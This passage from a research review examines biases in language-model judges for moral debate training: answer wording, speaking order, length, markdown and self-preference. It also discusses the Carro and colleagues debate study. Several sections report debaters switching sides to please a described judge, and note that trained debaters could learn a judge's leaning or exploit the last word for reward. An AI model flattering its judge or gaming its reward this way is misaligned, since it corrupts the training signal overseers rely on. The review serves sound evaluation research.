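Huang then replaced the answer words with neutral labels, as in "Answer A for yes or B for no." Each question had eight versions, which varied the verb (approve or oppose), which letter meant yes, and the order of the options. Any bias that remains after averaging over all eight is toward agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

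### Two models with different biases

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking and GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off show why the separation matters. Negative numbers in the table indicate a pull toward "no" or toward the option listed last.

| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, with "yes" listed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
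| Part due to position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Pull to the affirmative verdict, with neutral labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Each of these questions has an opposite, so an unbiased model would answer "yes" to half of them. Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, an apparent bias of −0.91. Almost all of this bias disappeared when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no". The model had favored the word "no" and the last option, and had little general tendency to reject things.

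Luna looks nearly unbiased on the yes-no questions, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%.

Swapping the order of the options can't reveal Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict, because the bias is the same in both orders and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Switching between "approve" and "oppose" doesn't isolate it either. "Yes" is the affirmative answer to both questions, so the effect attributed to the word "yes" also includes any pull toward the affirmative verdict. The pulls toward the word and the verdict can offset each other and leave a total near zero. An audit using only balanced yes-no questions would rank Luna among the best models in the study and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst.

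Both results need some caution. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched yes-no answers from Sonnet 4.5 were complete and readable. Luna's pull appeared with every set of labels and at every level of reasoning tested, but it depended on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

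More reasoning helped, though unevenly. It brought Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. At high reasoning effort, Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but its apparent bias hardly changed.

Huang's models answered dilemmas without reading a debate, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to debate judges. In the mathematics runs, the judge decided whether Alice won. If a prompt asks this as a yes-or-no question, a judge biased towards affirmative verdicts will favour Alice in every debate, and one biased towards the word "no" will favour Bob. In a moral debate, the same bias could favour opposite sides depending on whether the prompt asks "Was the doctor right to speak?" or "Was the doctor wrong to speak?"

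### Close decisions are the most exposed

The format matters most when the model has no strong view. Huang describes this with a formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's stance, θ, comes from a separate set of questions in which it rates how acceptable each course of action is. The model's susceptibility to the format is m, and s is small for a model that gives a firm answer even when its preference is slight.

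For example, if m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the two probabilities for an undecided model (θ = 0) are 0.66 and 0.34, so the format shifts the probability by 0.32. For a model that clearly supports the course (θ = 0.8), they are 0.97 and 0.88, a shift of only 0.09.

A judge that looks unbiased on easy moral questions could still be unreliable on hard ones. But the questions that are hard for a model are not always the ones that people disagree about.

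### Remedies a training loop can use

The most practical remedy for position bias is to judge each debate in both orders and average the results. Suppose the doctor's side wins 80% of verdicts when its speeches come first and 50% when they come second. Averaging gives it a reward of 0.65, whereas using a single order would give it 0.8 or 0.5 depending on an arbitrary choice. A training run that already collects eight verdicts per debate could take four in each order. Choosing the order at random for each debate also needs no extra verdicts and is fair on average, but in this example it leaves an error of 0.15 in each reward.

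Averaging a judge's verdicts over both speaking orders can't recover a preference that the judge doesn't have. If the judge always picks the first speaker, both debaters get 0.5 in every debate and learn nothing. This is much better than learning the wrong thing, but producing the verdicts still uses compute.

A stricter rule declares a tie unless both orders produce the same winner, which requires two verdicts instead of one. Soumik tested it on general chatbot answers, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zarei and colleagues had more success by letting the judge answer "equal" and making it reflect on each criterion before deciding, which together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. A training loop can use either method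 by giving both debaters 0.5 for a tie.

Telling the judge to be fair is riskier. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that one such instruction led a judge to choose option A only 26.6% of the time, when its choices had been more balanced before. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect statistically to separate it from the judge's preferences. In training, this estimate would need regular updating because the effect may change as the debaters' arguments change.

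Neutral labels are also easy to use. The judge can choose between "A" and "B", with the program randomly deciding which letter stands for which side. The assignment must be random because judges can favour one letter. Claude Opus 5 without thinking, for example, favoured B by 0.32 on Huang's scale. Labels remove the bias caused by the words "yes" and "no", but they only reveal the bias toward the affirmative verdict, without removing it. Asking which side wins, instead of whether a particular side wins, should avoid that bias because neither answer is affirmative.

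On a graded scale, the judge rates how acceptable each course is, or how much better one side argued. In Huang's study, a model's ratings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms of the question, while the yes-no biases reached 0.9. Huang averaged 24 forms per dilemma to estimate each stance, which would add a lot of computation to a training loop. The small spread suggests that one or two forms would come fairly close to that average. But order can also affect graded verdicts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order within a scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least position bias. Grades therefore provide a finer reward, but swapping the order is still necessary.

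Huang's last remedy removes the answer format. The model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records which course the first one chose. Two transcribing models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never recorded opposite choices in those responses. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings.

A training loop can use this method, but each verdict needs a second, short model call. A run with 250,000 debates and eight verdicts on each would need two million extra calls. The occasional response with no clear decision can count as a tie. Free text only fixes problems with how the judge answers. The judge still reads one side's speeches first, so the method needs to be combined with swapping.

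### Speeches that answer each other

A program can swap the order of the two speeches in a round when the debaters write them simultaneously. Neither debater has seen the other's speech, so the speeches make sense in either order. Later rounds can still refer to earlier ones, as long as the program only changes the order within a round.

When debaters take turns, the second speech replies to the first, so reversing them would make the judge read a rebuttal before the argument it rebuts. For this reason, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which ran moral debates with both simultaneous and sequential speeches, swapped the order of only the simultaneous ones. The mathematics runs have the same limitation, since Bob's critique makes no sense before Alice's solution.

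The alternative is to hold the debate again with the other side opening, as that study did, but the new debate will contain different arguments. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied a related setting, in which one strong model and two weaker ones discussed a question in turn. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group's final answers were more accurate.

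If the verdict changes when a debate is rewritten with the speaking order swapped, position bias is only one possible cause. The second speaker may have argued better because it could respond to the first, and a careful human reader might have been persuaded too. Averaging the two results still counts each side once in each position. This matters because the second speaker has an advantage in moral debates, and critics in training can learn to exploit having the last word. But it requires writing and judging every debate twice.

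Simultaneous rounds are therefore better when the judge has a strong position bias. But neither debater can answer the other's final speech, so a false claim made there goes unchallenged, whichever order the judge reads the speeches in.

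## Preference for long answers and for the judge's own style

Swapping the speaking order can't correct for a judge's preference for longer speeches or for a particular style, because a speech keeps its length and style in either position. These biases are also harder to measure than position bias, since longer text often contains more content, and a judge may prefer its own kind of writing because that writing is good.

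### Separating length from content

Researchers usually test for verbosity bias by padding an answer without adding information and asking the judge to compare the two versions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that padding can also change an answer's fluency and style, so the judge may be responding to those rather than to length. Researchers can avoid this by using answers that naturally differ in length, but then it is hard to be sure the answers are equally good.

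Soumik tested five judges on padded and shortened answers. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer from about 64 words to 178, and a fair judge should have declared a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer from about 485 words to 182, and a fair judge should have preferred the full one. The bias score for the padded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

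| Judge | Bias toward length (padded pairs) | Chose the full answer (cut pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

If a tie counts as half a win, Llama's score of +0.44 would give a padded speech an average reward of 0.72 instead of 0.5 against an equally good short one.

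The cut pairs show that Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't simply favour short answers. They are less informative about Llama and the Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass too. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts in 50, so it is better evidence that Claude doesn't reward padding than that it prefers brevity. The padded pairs are also imperfect, because in 16 of them the model's "expansion" was shorter than the original.

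More recent models also rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote it and where it appeared. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can be more complete, and the researchers have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments. They also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions, a result that is harder to explain by completeness.

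But people may favour longer answers too. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected scores from nine models and from human raters for 5,364 answers. The models gave longer answers higher scores, but the link practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. A judge's preference for length is a problem only where the people it stands in for don't share it.

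Model judges may respond to padding differently than human judges do, because models seem to track length more closely. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between model judges' ratings of verbosity and the raw length of the text, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

### Formatting and tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges in Soumik's study, and the two effects were about the same size for Llama. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except GPT-4o chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the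 time, compared with an average of 57% in a small human sample of two people who compared 30 of the pairs.

The effect varied by topic. The five judges' scores ranged from +0.40 to +1.00 for factual questions and from −0.45 to +0.40 for creative writing. It is unclear whether a moral speech is more like an answer to a factual question or a piece of creative writing. A debate about medical confidentiality is mostly continuous argument, but a debater could easily turn it into a bulleted list of considerations.

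There is less evidence about confident tone. Soumik varied only the formatting. The closest finding is what *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* calls concreteness bias, a preference for answers with citations, numbers and technical terms, whether or not these are correct. A debater arguing that the doctor should warn the partner might therefore gain by inventing a precise infection rate, which would make the speech sound authoritative. But this finding doesn't establish whether judges prefer "certainly" to "probably" when the content is identical.

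*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared model judges with people on actual debate speeches. The models gave lower scores overall but distinguished more sharply between strong and weak speeches. They also ranked the sources of the speeches differently than people did. The study did not trace these differences to tone or length, but they show that a judge can exaggerate how much better one speech is even when it picks the same winner as people.

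### Remedies for length and formatting

In Soumik's most successful method, the judge reasoned step by step, scored each answer on five criteria, and did this with the answers in both orders. On general chatbot answers, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%.

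None of the methods reliably reduced verbosity bias. The combined method lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.40 to 0.32, but raised it for the other four judges. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.56, and Claude's changed from −0.12 to +0.14. A judge can therefore agree with people more often overall while becoming more biased toward padded answers. Debate trainers who check only the overall agreement rate would miss the increased bias.

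The combined method also did badly on a set of 200 pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. These pairs are perhaps closer to a debate against a bluffer. Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because the method declared a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts, even if one answer was clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning worked better, raising Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. It also reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still a strong bias.

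A program can easily remove formatting before the judge reads the speeches. Length is harder to deal with because a program can't tell padding from argument. Trainers can set a word limit, but a debater with only 80 words of argument can still pad its speech to the limit.

Another option is to change the judge itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this with grade-school mathematics problems on reward models, which are trained to score answers directly instead of being prompted to judge them. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was biased against long answers. It preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Correcting for this bias changed the figures to 81.9% and 75.5%. An older model, DeBERTa, had the opposite bias, preferring the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and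 83.7% when it was verbose. The correction left it at about 46% for both, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it had little besides length to go on.

### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons. The eight judges together also ranked its answers first 69.3% of the time, so better answers may explain part of that preference. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, which may reflect weak answers rather than a lack of bias.

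Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank that each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank that the same answer received from the other seven models. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, even though they were not told who had written what. GPT-5.6 Sol had the strongest bias, at 2.94 places, compared with 0.97 for Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

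Estimates of bias toward related models depend just as much on the choice of measure. *Who Judges Matters* studied four model families, with no judge assessing its own text. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), but this difference arose because Qwen wrote better answers. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, with each family receiving 7.6 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges.

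These comparisons show that judges disagree about whose answers are better, but not which judge is right. That takes an outside standard.

### Comparing the judge with an outside standard

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, start from a simple model of a judge choosing between its own answer and another model's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias toward itself. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is again the logistic function, and an unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(δ). Self-preference is the average difference between the two:

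DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. Since nobody knows δ, the researchers estimated the gold judge's verdicts by combining those of three other models. When two Llama models were compared, the larger one got 66% of the wins under these gold verdicts and 63% under human annotators' verdicts, though the two sets of verdicts agreed on only 74% of individual questions.

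Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while the gold verdicts favoured them 54.5% of the time. Without the correction, Qwen would seem to have a mild self-preference, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

The formula also implies that self-preference, like answer format, affects close decisions most. A bias of b = 0.4 raises the judge's chance of choosing its own answer by 9.9 percentage points when δ = 0, but by only 1.5 points when δ = 3.

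Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, poor judgment can also raise the score. If the gold verdicts favor a weak model's answers 10% of the time and that model judges by picking at random, it favors its own answers 50% of the time and scores 40 points without any self-preference. In a later paper, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues make a related criticism, citing a finding by Roytburg and colleagues that judges' uncertainty accounts for about 90% of measured self-preference.

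Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as the standard. Three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the researchers fitted a regression to the models' scores. Leaving out a term for the quality being scored, it is:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error

The value a measures how lenient the judge is, and β measures how closely its scores follow people's. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. "Family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it, so λ measures family preference. For example, with a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40 when people rated both at 0.5.

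The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own families. These biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, which is similar in size to the bias.

This is a better standard than other models' verdicts when the goal is to replace human judges. But it assumes that people and the judge share every other bias. If a judge favours a certain style more than people do, and also writes in that style, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. The method would also be harder to apply to moral arguments. The researchers left out overly subjective requests and averaged the three raters' scores, and an average can hide disagreement among readers.

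### Removing the style and adding labels

Chae and colleagues had ten models choose elements for a story without writing it. Each model picked 20 elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

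When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

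Labels had a much larger effect. The researchers presented selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and their true source made no measurable difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges rated "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" ones. In a second test, on research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

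Ansari and colleagues found no such effect from real names. When they named the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Seeing its own name may influence a judge less than being told outright that the work is its own.

The two studies also disagree about judging without labels. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight models, while Chae and colleagues found almost none. The most likely reason is that the medical judges read actual prose. Other evidence suggests that writing style contributes to the bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In *Who Judges Matters*, word fragments were about twice as predictable to a judge in text from its own model family as in text from other families. Accounting for this predictability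 reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Some bias remained in both studies, so part of it may come from shared ideas about what makes a good answer.

### What this means for debates

When one model plays both debaters, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, self-preference can't favour either debater, because both are equally similar to the judge. It can still favour individual speeches, because a model writes somewhat differently on each attempt, and a speech that happens to sound more like the judge has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its argument.

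When the debaters are different models, a judge's self-preference can favour one of them. In one set of single-round debates about grade-school mathematics, with no training, seven models debated before four judges. The table shows how five of the debaters ranked under each judge, with 1 as the best.

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judge | Llama 3 8B judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
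| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Four of these five debaters did better before judges from their own company. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which both GPT judges ranked higher than the Llama judges did. Comparing ranks for the same debater mostly controls for differences in debater quality, but these are old models, and the experiment covered only questions with right answers.

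The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the debaters and label the debaters A and B. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when there are no human scores. A panel helps with biases that differ between families, but not with those that all models share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same text did not. Neither a panel nor swapping the debaters' order addresses this shared bias.

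A third model could also rewrite both speeches in a common style before the judge reads them. This would address differences in formatting and tone, as well as some self-preference, but it would require extra model calls for every debate. The rewriting could also repair a weak argument or damage a subtle one.

### Moral arguments

Direct tests of either bias on moral arguments are hard to find. Researchers who use model judges on moral questions mostly take precautions instead:

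- In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a judge compares two arguments about a moral dilemma on 15 measures of quality. Its prompt tells it not to be influenced by length or style beyond what those measures require.
- *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify other models' moral advice because GPT-4o was not one of the models under test.
- *EvalMORAAL* (2025) scored each model's moral reasoning by how often other models found it coherent, so a model's opinion of itself didn't count.
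- *MoReBench* (2025), which introduced the dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar re-examined, rated possible judges by their worst accuracy score across five categories, three of them for answers from particular models. This penalised judges that were accurate about only some models' answers.

These are sensible steps, but they don't show how large the biases are or whether the precautions work. An instruction to ignore length is especially doubtful, because telling a judge to be fair about order has made it less balanced.

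Both biases would plausibly carry over to moral arguments. Self-preference depended little on subject in Ansari and colleagues' study, appearing in all 30 medical specialties and varying far more between judges than between specialties. Moral arguments also lack an answer key that could correct a judge who favors a weak but well-presented case. But some judges' preference for markdown nearly disappeared in creative writing, so a bias measured on factual answers may be much weaker on moral prose.

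Judges may also favour moral reasoning that resembles their own, and rewriting arguments to change their style wouldn't settle whether they do. Machidon and colleagues found that the leading models' reasons overlapped with each other much more than with people's. If a judge favours familiar reasons, a debater that argues like another leading model could beat one that gives the reasons people find most important. A judge from a different model family might not help, because its reasons would probably be similar too. Self-preference would also be hard to distinguish from a moral leaning, because a judge that always protects a patient's secret will tend to favour arguments for protecting it, which are also the arguments it would have written itself.

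A direct test could separate the effects of style and reasoning on a judge's verdicts. To test whether each judge favours its own wording, several models would rewrite the same human-written moral argument while keeping its reasons. To test whether a judge favours its own kind of reasoning, one model would then write several arguments for the same conclusion, some using reasons typical of the judge and others using reasons typical of people. Human verdicts on the same texts would show which of the judge's preferences people share.

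## Moral dilemmas debated before a model judge

Most of the biases described so far come from judges comparing summaries, stories or chatbot answers. The experiment closest to debate training on moral questions is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, in which Carro and colleagues had models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before a model judge. They did not train any models, and the ones they used are now old. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes training a small model on moral arguments, but the model judged its own work and had no opponent. Its choices became less sensitive to the order of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve.

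### How the debates worked

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions. Of these, 200 came from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions, and 50 from MoCa, a set of dilemmas from cognitive science papers. The other 50 were contested opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions. The researchers acknowledge that a stable answer is fairly weak evidence of a belief.

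Claude 3.5 Haiku judged three kinds of contest. Debaters spoke three times each, in about 200 words per turn.

- **Simultaneous debate:** Each pair of models argued both sides, and the judge read every debate in both orders. This produced 24 verdicts per dilemma.
- **Sequential debate:** One model chose a side and spoke first, and the other had to argue the opposite side. They then debated again with the second model choosing and opening, for 12 verdicts per dilemma.
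- **Consultancy:** Each model argued both sides with no opponent, for eight verdicts per dilemma.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, the model choosing a side read a description of the judge. The researchers wrote this description to clash with the model's own belief. In one case, the model put duty above revenge, and the researchers described a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often dropped their own answer and argued for the one the described judge would like, but they rarely dropped it when they had no description.

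Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy. However, the prompt gave the models the goal of convincing the judge, so switching sides was also a sensible way to follow instructions and doesn't show that a model's own answer had changed.

The motive matters little for a reward signal. Debaters who can choose their side earn more by defending whatever the judge already favours, so their answers reveal more about the judge than about the moral question. During training, they could learn the judge's leaning from its verdicts, without a written description.

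Haiku, the actual judge, was told to be objective and did not play the role described to the debaters. Many debaters had therefore picked a side to please a judge who didn't exist, which makes the next result harder to interpret.

### Taking turns

In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing of models except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair held 290 of these debates, so a judge indifferent to speaking order would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and 162 or more only about one time in 40. Carro and colleagues attribute the advantage to the second speaker's extra opportunity to attack and to having the last word.

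Their design allows another explanation. The first speaker had often chosen a side it disagreed with, to suit the described judge, so the second speaker had to argue the other side, which was often the answer the models gave when asked alone. If Haiku also preferred that answer, second speakers would have won more often even without any advantage from speaking second. Swapping which model opens doesn't solve this, because when both models choose the same side, whichever one opens argues that side.

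Speaking last may well help a debater, but these debates can't show by how much. Assigning the sides at random would make it possible to measure the effect. If the advantage is real, part of a debater's reward depends on when it speaks. For this reason, the same group used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 study of factual claims, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

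*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) provides clearer evidence that turn-taking changes moral verdicts, although its debates had no separate judge. Models discussed 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, chosen because commenters disagreed about them, and tried to agree on who was to blame within four rounds. In the parallel version, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's. In the turn-based version, the second model read the first model's verdict and reasons before giving its own.

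When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in parallel, they agreed in the first round on 66% of posts. When they took turns, they agreed on nearly 90% if Claude answered first, but only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a debater's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to copy others. The last column of the table shows the factor by which a model's odds of giving a verdict changed when another debater had already given it in the same round.

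| Model | Changed its first verdict (parallel debates) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% to 3.1% | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2% to 34.1% | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% to 41.2% | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 had a 50% chance of clearing the person who wrote the post, first reading a verdict that cleared them would raise that chance to about 90%. Claude's chance would barely change. GPT-4.1 was therefore the model most influenced by a verdict it read before giving its own, although it was also the least likely to change a verdict it had already given.

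It isn't clear which of these tendencies a debate judge would show, since a judge reads two opposing cases instead of one. But the result suggests two precautions. Model judges on a panel should vote before seeing one another's verdicts, or their agreement may only reflect who voted first. They should also give no verdict until the debate ends, since giving a provisional one could make them ignore later arguments.

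### Arguing for what the debater believes

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3, which implies that o3 should win 76% of their debates. It won 80%. The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for and against its own belief. All four models had a higher rating when arguing for their belief, and consultants were also more persuasive when doing so.

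The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, that is good for debate training, because sincere arguments would earn more reward. But the debaters' beliefs may have matched the judge's. The paper groups the dilemmas by the principle the models put first, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise, which suggests the four debaters usually agreed. If Haiku, the judge, agreed with them, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for Haiku's.

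Dilemmas on which two debaters hold opposite beliefs could distinguish between the two explanations. Both debaters could argue the same side against the same opponent. If sincerity helps, the one that believes its case should win more often.

Another result makes the sincerity explanation less convincing. The researchers had a second model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments that the same debater had made for and against its belief on the same dilemma. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

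Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they doubt that findings about human liars apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that the less popular side of a dilemma needs more defending. For example, in a dilemma about whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating, the case for ignoring it needs more reasons and examples than the familiar case for reporting it.

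The two results also come from different judges, since Haiku decided which answer was right after a whole debate and GPT-5-chat assessed single speeches. They still show that verdicts and ratings of argument quality can conflict, and an outcome-based reward depends only on the verdict. Nobody showed these debates to people, so it is unknown whether human verdicts would have matched Haiku's verdicts or GPT-5-chat's ratings.

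### Why the judge kept giving the same answer

Haiku usually gave the same answer to a dilemma whoever was debating. The table shows the average share of verdicts that went to its more common answer. A small number of random verdicts would also tend to favor one answer by chance, so the last column gives the share that random verdicts would produce.

| Format | Verdicts per dilemma | Share for the usual answer | Share expected from coin flips |
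|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part and that the debaters' identity and style made little difference, but the second claim is too strong. Each pair argued both sides in simultaneous debates, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have let each debater win exactly half the time. But o3 won 80% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even if o3 won every debate in which it argued for the judge's usual answer, it must have won 60% of the others, so at least 30% of the verdicts in that pairing went against the judge's usual answer.

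The same calculation across all six pairings gives an average of at least 14%. Haiku actually departed from its usual answer in 15.5% of verdicts, so differences in debating skill could explain nearly all of these departures, most of which favored the stronger debater.

One side may have been so strong because the judge had a moral leaning, as the researchers suggest, or because that side had the better case.

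Many of the dilemmas have an obvious answer. One is whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and another is whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. MoralChoice, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), includes such questions by design. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them, and 680 in which neither is, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Carro and colleagues discarded questions on which any debater wavered, which probably removed more of the ambiguous scenarios than the clear ones.

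The consultancy sessions provide some evidence that the judge had its own answer before reading the arguments. In half the sessions, the consultant argued against the judge's usual answer and nobody argued for it. Haiku still gave that answer in at least 55% of those sessions, so it can't have been relying only on the arguments it read. But this also fits the other explanation, because a judge can know the case against bribery without hearing it.

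The prompt may also have contributed. It asked Haiku to decide which debater was more convincing and then to name the right answer, so a judge that relied on its own moral view was partly following the prompt. It also listed the two possible answers. If their order never changed, a preference for the first or second position would look like a moral belief.

The judge's verdicts varied somewhat. In simultaneous debate, it ruled for each side at least once on every dilemma, including the one about the bribe. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that adding persuasive cues to a dilemma, such as other people's opinions, changed 10.0% to 12.1% of models' verdicts.

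The simplest missing check is to ask Haiku each question before it reads a debate, as the same group did with its judges in the 2026 study. But a model's answer can change as soon as it is told it is in a debate. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash cleared the writer of the post in about 27% of cases when it answered alone, but in about 51% when it gave its first verdict in a debate, before reading any reply. A better test would compare clear and ambiguous dilemmas. If Haiku is consistent because one side has the better case, its verdicts should become much less consistent on the ambiguous dilemmas. If a moral leaning explains the consistency, they should stay consistent, and judges with different leanings should give different answers after reading the same debates.

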